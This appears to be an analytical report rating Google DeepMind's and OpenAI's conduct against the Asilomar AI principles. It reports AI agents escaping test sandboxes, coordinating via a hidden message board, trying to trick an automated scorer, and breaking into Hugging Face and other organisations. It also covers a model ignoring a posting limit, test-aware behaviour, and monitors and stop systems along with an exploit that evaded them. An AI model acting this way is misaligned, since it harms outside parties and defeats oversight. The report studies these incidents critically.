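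But the framework has also lost some of its numbers, including the numerical example that Zhu found missing from version 3.0 and a schedule for testing. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* explains that under version 1.0, Google meant to test its models at least once for every sixfold increase in computing power and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Under version 3.1, Google tests a new model before its first release, and tests later versions if it judges that they have changed enough to matter. A fixed schedule can be a poor fit for the actual risk, but it lets outsiders tell when a company has missed a test.

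Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security, but criticised the new governance section for not identifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The section is a single paragraph, in which Google calls its governance structure "well-established and comprehensive". Readers can't tell from it whether Hassabis or Legg has a veto.

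The framework partly meets principle 21. Google has a detailed plan for catastrophic risks and keeps working on it, which is more than the minimum the principle requires. However, the strength of its safeguards can depend on what competitors do as well as on the expected impact, and most of the safeguards don't apply to a model in training. Hassabis deserves most of the credit and blame because he runs the company that wrote the framework, and Legg deserves a smaller share because of his safety council.

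### The missing document for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. At Seoul, Google had promised to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to be transparent about its risk assessments and their results.

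Google did not dispute that the card was missing. A spokesperson said the model had gone through "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations, and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had first given that answer on 2 April, and a week later it had still not published the card. The company also told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

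This defence is weak because the promises were about risks to the public, and the public could use the experimental version. If a company can delay its safety documents by calling a release experimental, it can decide for itself when its promises start to apply.

Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and updated it in June. The AI Agent Index, a database of information about AI agents, records that Google eventually named the tests it had used for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Google also claimed fewer violations of its usage policies than with the previous generation, but didn't publish the absolute numbers.

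Principle 6 says that AI systems should be safe, and verifiably so where feasible. Nobody has shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe, but for three weeks outsiders had only Google's word that it was safe, and the April card showed that publishing something was feasible. "Verifiably" would mean very little if it required only checks by Google's own engineers, as Google could argue, because any company can say that it has checked. The verdict is "partly in line". Hassabis had the authority to publish a model card, whatever the rest of Alphabet wanted, so the delay is easier to attribute to him than the military contracts are.

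Google's practice improved after the dispute. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Gemini 3 Pro card 18 November 2025, the day the model was released. Google DeepMind also published a separate report on how it had applied the framework to the model.

### Gemini 4 Argon

The next major test was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google gave it first to a group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems against attack. The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* that Google restricted access because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, and that it was taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before their release. On 13 October, Google published a model card and a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa,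 2026).

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for information about biological weapons. It also couldn't rule out that the model was near the tracked level for stealth, at which an AI system might undermine human oversight. Google responded with additional safeguards and a new system for monitoring AI agents. It found that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research but was not significantly accelerating the research from end to end.

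Google used the framework as intended. It tested for specific dangers, found that it could no longer rule them out, limited the first release and published its reasons. The report also covers testing by outside organisations.

The AI blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, liked the length of Google's report but was less pleased with its contents. He often couldn't tell what the scores meant, and he found that Google had switched between older Gemini models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. Google also kept its description of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. Argon is much better than its predecessors at detecting when it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better in tests than in ordinary use. thezvi thought the effect on the results was unclear.

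Google again released a model before publishing its safety report, though this gap was less serious than the one in 2025. The trusted defenders received Argon, without its usual restrictions on cybersecurity work, about two weeks before the report came out. The framework allows this, because Google can skip the full assessment for a small group of trusted testers if the responsible internal body accepts the risk. The defenders needed an unrestricted model to find flaws in their own systems, and few people were in a position to misuse it.

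On present evidence, Google's handling of Argon was in line with principle 21. It was probably in line with principle 6 as well, but almost all the evidence comes from Google.

### The Gemini incident of May 2026

In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a test of its cybersecurity abilities. The security firm Irregular ran the test, which involved fictional companies, and had unintentionally given the model internet access. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) called it the first known case in which Google's AI had breached outside systems on its own.

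Irregular told the affected AI laboratories about the problem in late July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, but Google said nothing in public until 18 September, when it confirmed a report in The Wall Street Journal. Google said it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the company had made sure the three organisations knew, and that Gemini had believed their websites were part of the test, according to a statement quoted in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*.

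Google gave two reasons for not announcing the incident. It said that it didn't regard the model as misaligned, since the model had stopped itself in all three cases before doing any damage, and that its safety checks had worked as intended. The first point is significant if true, because Anthropic's model did not stop in a similar situation. The second is hard to accept, because the test was supposed to keep the model away from real companies and failed to do so three times. It was good that Gemini stopped, but relying on the model's own restraint means the outer safeguards have already failed.

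Under principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system has caused harm. Google acted in line with this even if unauthorised access counts as harm, because the cause is known and Google says the companies concerned were aware of the incident. Principle 7 does not require telling anyone else, so principle 4, on transparency among AI developers, is a better fit. Google acted only partly in line with that principle. It worked with Irregular on the changes to its tests, but other researchers, who could have learned from the incident in July or August, had to wait for a newspaper to uncover it.

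The reports don't show who decided to keep quiet. Adkins works for Google and not specifically for DeepMind, so someone outside DeepMind may have made the decision. Hassabis could probably have pressed for disclosure of an incident involving his own model, but there isn't enough evidence to blame him for the silence. Legg and Dean had no known part in it.

### AlphaFold and the limits on publishing

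The best evidence in Hassabis's favour is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These shapes are important for understanding diseases and designing drugs, but determining a single one in the laboratory can take years. In July 2021, DeepMind published the method and code, and with the European Bioinformatics Institute it released a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures, including those of nearly all human proteins. A year later it expanded the database to more than 200 million structures, covering almost every protein known to science.

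Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The Nobel committee said that more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold. DeepMind could have sold access to the predictions but gave them away, in line with principle 14, on benefiting as many people as possible, and principle 4. Hassabis had made the project a priority and had the authority to keep the results private, so there is strong reason to credit him with the release.

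DeepMind was less open with the next version, AlphaFold 3. It described the system in Nature in May 2024 without releasing the code, and scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website that limited the number of predictions and excluded commercial work. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest, because other researchers couldn't check or build on the results. DeepMind released the code that November and made the model's weights available to academics on request. By then Hassabis also ran Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AlphaFold to develop drugs, which gave him a commercial reason to keep the system from competitors. The release was partly in line with principle 4, since DeepMind gave academics most of what they wanted, but six months late.

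In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said the company had added layers of review and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its teams could still publish.

The researchers attributed the secrecy to competition. Principle 4 should allow secrecy for better reasons, such as when a paper would help someone make a weapon. Their account is anonymous and DeepMind has continued to publish a lot of research, so the verdict is "partly in line". If the report is accurate, Hassabis is responsible for the policy as chief executive. Dean and Legg may have had a say in it, but the evidence doesn't show what they advised.

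Google also had less to lose from releasing AlphaFold than from publishing the research it embargoed. It earned most of its money from advertising in 2021, so giving away the structures of proteins did little harm to its business, while papers about chatbots could help OpenAI compete with Google's main products. DeepMind was most open where openness harmed Google's business least, so AlphaFold is strong evidence of what Hassabis wanted to do with AI but much weaker evidence of what he would give up to do it.

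## Safety, openness and military work at OpenAI under Altman

Altman has more control over OpenAI than Hassabis has over Google DeepMind. He has run the company since 2019, apart from his brief dismissal in November 2023, and no parent company can sign contracts on his behalf. Sutskever ran OpenAI's research until he left in May 2024, so he shares responsibility for what the company published and how it studied safety before then, but not for what it did in 2026.

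### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018, OpenAI published a Charter promising that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI said it feared a late race that left no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

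The promise was consistent with principle 5 and went beyond it, since the principle doesn't ask anyone to drop out of a race. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a competitor was careful enough and how close it was to success, so OpenAI could always find a reason to carry on if it didn't want to stop. OpenAI also cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) as part of its case that its structure gave it good incentives.

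When Altman restated OpenAI's aims in *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, he left out the promise to step aside (Altman, 2026), as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles*. Altman wrote that he expected "periods" in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

Altman promised in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't explain this change. He could reasonably have argued that putting OpenAI's staff and computers behind a single competitor would further concentrate power, which much of the document is about preventing.

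The timing makes the omission look worse. When Altman published his principles in 2026, OpenAI was less than two years from its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, and a close competitor would presumably have a similar timetable. An automated researcher is not AGI as the Charter defines it, but the clause was much closer to applying in 2026 than in 2018.

Altman didn't formally withdraw the Charter, and OpenAI has kept it on its website, so it is unclear whether the Charter's promise still stands. His new principles are partly in line with Asilomar principle 5, because he still expects to cooperate before dangerous steps but no longer commits the company to a specific form of cooperation.

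### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike began leading OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the team would have 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" and four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people.

The words "to date" made the pledge smaller than it sounded, because they fixed it at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, that amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. It would still have been enough for a very large research programme.

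Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave the team this computing power, citing half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, less than a year into its planned four years, and moved the remaining researchers to other groups.

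Principle 21 doesn't specify how much effort is commensurate with a risk, but OpenAI had given its own estimate for superintelligence. It had said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, admitted that it had no way to control such a system, and stated the resources it would devote to finding one. By that estimate, giving the team much less went against principle 21. Perhaps 20% was more than the team could put to good use, but then OpenAI should have corrected the figure publicly.

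Altman bears most of the responsibility, since a chief executive can settle a dispute over computing power. Sutskever's part is less clear. He led the team that didn't get enough computing power, but he didn't join Leike's complaint, and when he left he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, and the two now in use are "High" and "Critical".

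In April 2025, the company added a clause about competitors. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*, a Greek account of TechCrunch's reporting, lists the conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
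- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

Google has a similar rule, but OpenAI's is better because it includes a duty to tell the public. A competitor, journalist or regulator could then challenge a decision to use the clause, though OpenAI would still make that decision alone. The conditions don't require OpenAI to approach the other developer first, even though both might well belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The clause is only partly in line with principle 5, because a conditional promise to respond to another developer's corner-cutting is a poor substitute for active cooperation. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

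Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed that the same revision no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. According to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which drew on Fortune's reporting, OpenAI also stopped testing models for persuasion and manipulation before release, and would instead handle those risks through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used its products. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-made disinformation, thought this underestimated the danger. A safety researcher who asked not to be named thought the change was reasonable because such risks are hard to measure before release.

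The same report describes a major loosening of OpenAI's release rules, from ruling out any model above "medium" risk to considering "High" models with suitable safeguards. The change is smaller than that description suggests, because the old limit already applied to the risk that remained after OpenAI had added safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes Astra as the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The decision to rate it Critical counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company could have called the evidence inconclusive and avoided the extra requirements.

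Two reports from the previous month are less reassuring. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework altogether, and that its new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

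The rewrite was necessary because the framework mainly governed what OpenAI did before release for models below the Critical level. In its August post on the rewrite and the training pause, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. Like Google's, the framework is partly in line with principle 21, because OpenAI planned carefully for dangerous products but much less so for dangerous experiments.

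### From publishing research to withholding it

When Altman, Musk, Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, they said the company would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. But in January 2016, Sutskever wrote in an email to Musk and Altman that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email eight years later.

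The Charter made part of this public in 2018, stating that OpenAI published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to make it publish less in the future. OpenAI first did this in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in stages until November. Principle 4, on transparency, does not rule out such a delay. Altman's *Our principles* now calls the worry "misplaced", but says it led OpenAI to release systems gradually and learn from each one.

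OpenAI broke more sharply with its earlier openness over GPT-4. Its technical report of March 2023 gave no details of the model's size or architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the training data or the method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that month that competition was the main reason, because GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to build and many others wanted to do the same. He said safety was not yet as important a reason, though he expected it to become one. Of OpenAI's earlier openness he said "we were wrong", because it made no sense to give away something that would one day be extremely powerful.

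His argument for secrecy about very powerful AI is serious, and he had made a version of it before he signed the principles. But it doesn't justify withholding GPT-4's details, since by his own account the danger lay mostly in the future. Even a reader who accepts the argument could ask why OpenAI withheld the amount of computing power, which would have helped regulators and been of little use to a criminal. Withholding the details went against principle 4, and both Sutskever and Altman are responsible.

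At the same time, OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks, including dangerous answers that outside testers had obtained from early versions. This was in line with the same principle. The company also moved back a little toward openness in August 2025, when it released two language models whose weights anyone could download, its first since GPT-2. Since then it has disclosed more about its failures, of which there were many in 2026, while still keeping most of its methods secret.

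### Military work

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept reported that the company then deleted the reference to military and warfare uses but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as securing open-source software, was compatible with its mission.

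The change falls outside principle 18 because OpenAI kept its ban on weapons, so this report gives no verdict on it. It still mattered in practice because it allowed OpenAI to take military contracts. In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on systems that protect people from drone attacks. A system that shoots down unmanned drones is a weapon, but hardly a lethal one in the sense of principle 18. In June 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military and administrative uses.

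OpenAI's agreement of 28 February 2026 with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, is harder to assess. Anthropic had refused to give the administration unrestricted military use of its AI, and the government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Desmarais reported that OpenAI then "stepped in to fill the void". Some users boycotted ChatGPT in protest.

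OpenAI's published terms allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. They barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That limit depends on those rules, some of which the Pentagon writes itself. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, under its own safeguards and with its own security-cleared staff involved. If so, it kept more practical control than Google did two months later.

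Altman said he shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. But Anthropic was holding out for firmer limits, and its position was much weaker once a competitor had signed. Within days, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* suggested that his April document was partly an indirect reply to criticism of the deal.

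The verdict under principle 18 is "impossible to judge", for the same reason as with Google's classified contract. The agreement is clearly attributable to Altman, who announced it himself and defended it in person.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had instructed them to do this. The test measured how well they could exploit software flaws, and some of its tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked together through an improvised message board and looked for ways to cheat.

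OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages through an internal software store and used it to reach the internet | A team noticed, but the leaders of incident response didn't grasp the significance |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Staff on call traced this to a cybersecurity test and its message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test |
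| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software store after taking control of it | Took it offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Responded to an alert, connected the activity to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

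Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI took three more days to discover that its own agents were responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them. The company already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on this evaluation. The strongest evidence against OpenAI comes from its own tests, which showed that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

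The attack went against principle 6, on safety. OpenAI could fairly say that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about and that it had to switch off some safeguards to measure their full ability, but both are also reasons to monitor such a test more closely than any other. An on-call employee made the decision of 27 June, and nothing suggests that Altman knew of it. But he is responsible for a more basic failure. His company was warning the world about AI cyberattacks while it left its own cyberattack tests without its best monitoring.

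### Telling people what went wrong

OpenAI handled disclosure of the attack much better than prevention. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it realised it was involved, and announced this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Five weeks later it published a 37-page report. It also gave around 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including their unedited reasoning, to METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. They published 91 pages of their own.

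METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Most earlier accounts had described the agents as stealing the answers to a test. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI reported that the effort was pointless because its version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to evade.

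Forlini noted that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. More importantly, METR and Redwood examined only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the decisions that staff made in May and June. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of what its employees did. Still, people can largely find out why the attack happened, so OpenAI's handling of it was in line with principle 7.

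OpenAI treated Australia worse. SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government, which couldn't find out the reason for the intrusion until it knew about it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public in September. Because OpenAI did eventually tell the government, its conduct was partly in line with principle 7.

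In the same month, OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing its models' misbehaviour more systematically, even when it did not yet understand the causes. LBCI's *أوبن إيه آي تتعهد بكشف انحرافات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that OpenAI published the policy with six cases in which models had acted without permission, concealed mistakes or misused online services. By late October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

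California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he calls the hack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth and speed before safety, and says it was one of 80 known incidents. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports the allegation as more than 80 escapes from containment. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

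No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations, which makes the number plausible, though a single escape can affect several organisations. The company's reply is true, since models from Google, Anthropic and Meta have also broken into outside systems, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI overlooked weeks of warnings.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

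After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, which it had declined to do in 2023. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but some smaller-scale training continued.

The second pause came in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents that had probed government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked it instead to a research model that got through a gap in the network filters on 20 September, and reported that the mechanism for stopping the model had failed. Later evidence favours TechSpot's explanation.

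The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, which was 11 days after the escape on 20 September. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of the rebuilt environment. They found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed them. It said the agents had found no easy way out that also hid their activity from its monitors. However, The Straits Times reported that a review by METR and Redwood earlier in the year had found an exploit that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

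Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The pauses and the shelving were in line with principle 21, and Altman deserves credit for them. They were expensive, and OpenAI acted alone. It used the time to find and close security holes, although Google's chief executive had argued in 2023 that a company stopping alone would achieve little.

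The restraint should count for less than it would have before July. By then OpenAI had broken into another company, and lawmakers and regulators were watching. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for restraint, because a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product. Pausing for 11 days after an accident is a much smaller burden than monitoring every experiment beforehand. Disclosure and delay don't change the verdict on the July attack, because OpenAI chose a risk that harmed Hugging Face and the other organisations.

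There is some evidence that the changes work. In September, OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, this had taken more than a week. The figures come from OpenAI, though publishing them meant admitting to a second escape.

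### An automated researcher by March 2028

Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve themselves rapidly. In October 2025, Altman publicly set two goals for automating AI research: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

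The intern does not yet improve itself in the full sense of the principle, because people choose the research and often step in when it goes wrong. The planned researcher would come much closer. OpenAI is building it step by step, so it would be odd to wait until it exists before asking about controls.

In a July post, OpenAI described a new internal model that kept looking for ways out of its sandbox where earlier models would have given up. In one test, the model had to train a small language model as efficiently as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post the results only to an internal chat channel, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions instead and submitted them to the software site GitHub. The harm was trivial, but the incident was an early warning because the model disregarded a limit while doing AI research.

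The promised controls are now fairly detailed:

- **Isolation.** OpenAI trains its frontier models without access to the live internet and has its strongest models try to break out.
- **Monitoring.** Other AI models watch the reasoning and actions of every frontier model in training. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
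- **A central stop.** The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a system that every research job must ask for permission before a model can produce output. It can halt a model within 35 seconds, and if the system itself fails, all the models stop. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case.
- **Outside assessors.** Four independent evaluators will have access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

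OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop development if continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". It hasn't defined "unacceptable" and will judge this itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This leaves open whether either body must agree before a risky project continues.

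Altman announced the dates for automated research in 2025, but OpenAI built most of these controls in the second half of 2026, after its agents had escaped. The earlier arrangements were not "strict", since the company was not properly monitoring the tests in which its most capable research models ran. The present ones might be, but the outside assessors have only just begun. OpenAI's pursuit of automated research is partly in line with principle 22, and Altman is responsible both for setting the target and for introducing the controls late.

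## Control of OpenAI, from the 2023 dismissal to Musk's lawsuit

Under principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, "rather than one state or organization". OpenAI has promised something similar since 2015, and four signatories have fought over who should run it and for whose benefit. Sutskever and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Musk sued him in 2024, accusing him of turning a charity into a business. Principles 14 and 15, on sharing AI's benefits and the prosperity it creates, are also relevant because OpenAI's ownership determines who gets its profits.

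Principle 23 covers only superintelligence, which OpenAI is trying to build but hasn't yet. Whoever controls the company if it succeeds will control the superintelligence, so the principle is useful only if it applies to the company's structure before then.

### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that would advance AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A non-profit has no shareholders, so nobody could own a share of its profits. According to the text Conn (2015) posted on FLI's website the same day, in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. OpenAI's own page now omits "safely", which makes the promise stronger than the one the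 founders seem to have made. These statements predate the Asilomar conference, so this report does not judge them.

OpenAI (2019) then announced that it would need billions of dollars, largely for computing power, and created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and the non-profit would own everything above that. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so, as TechCrunch pointed out, someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after receiving $1 billion.

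Later investors negotiated their own caps. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. The cap makes a large difference to how much the non-profit gets from the same return (the eightfold cap in the table is only an illustration):

| Cap on a $10 million investment | Total return | Investor keeps | Non-profit gets |
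|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 8 times | $1.5 billion | $80 million | $1.42 billion |
| No cap | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing |

The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged these reports. If the increases compounded, a cap would double in about four years.

The 2019 rules protected the non-profit's control as well as its money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The structure fit principle 15 because it had a definite mechanism for sharing extreme wealth, though the limit of a hundredfold return was generous. Altman, Sutskever and McCauley were on the eight-member board at the time, and Sutskever co-wrote the announcement.

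OpenAI later planned to remove the business from the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, began reviewing the plan in October 2024. In May 2025, The Decoder reported, OpenAI replaced it with one that left the non-profit in charge. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to pressure from the two attorneys general. The department is praising its own work, but OpenAI also says that it made several changes after talking to the attorneys general.

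OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit), and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. They all now own ordinary stock, with no cap on returns.

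Under the old rules, once an investor had reached the cap, every further dollar from that stake went to the non-profit. With a 26% share, the foundation gains 26 cents from each extra dollar of the company's value and the other shareholders gain 74 cents, however valuable the company becomes. In return, the foundation profits from the company's growth without waiting for investors to reach their caps. The change therefore benefits the foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, but benefits investors if it does spectacularly well, which is when Principle 15 matters most.

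The foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so its value would have to exceed roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. OpenAI calls the extra stake "significant" but doesn't give its size. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks.

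### What the attorneys general obtained

The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalisation on a long list of conditions. The fullest text is the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The most important conditions are these:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. This power comes from a special class of shares, Class N.
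- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company.
- The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, and must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

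The duty to publish the Charter may explain why it is still online, even though Altman's 2026 principles omit the Charter's promise to stop competing. Delaware's conditions also require the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, so Altman is probably less free to abandon that promise than his document suggests.

The rule that puts the mission first covers safety and security, but not the distribution of wealth. Directors can consider shareholders' returns when they decide what to charge or whom to serve.

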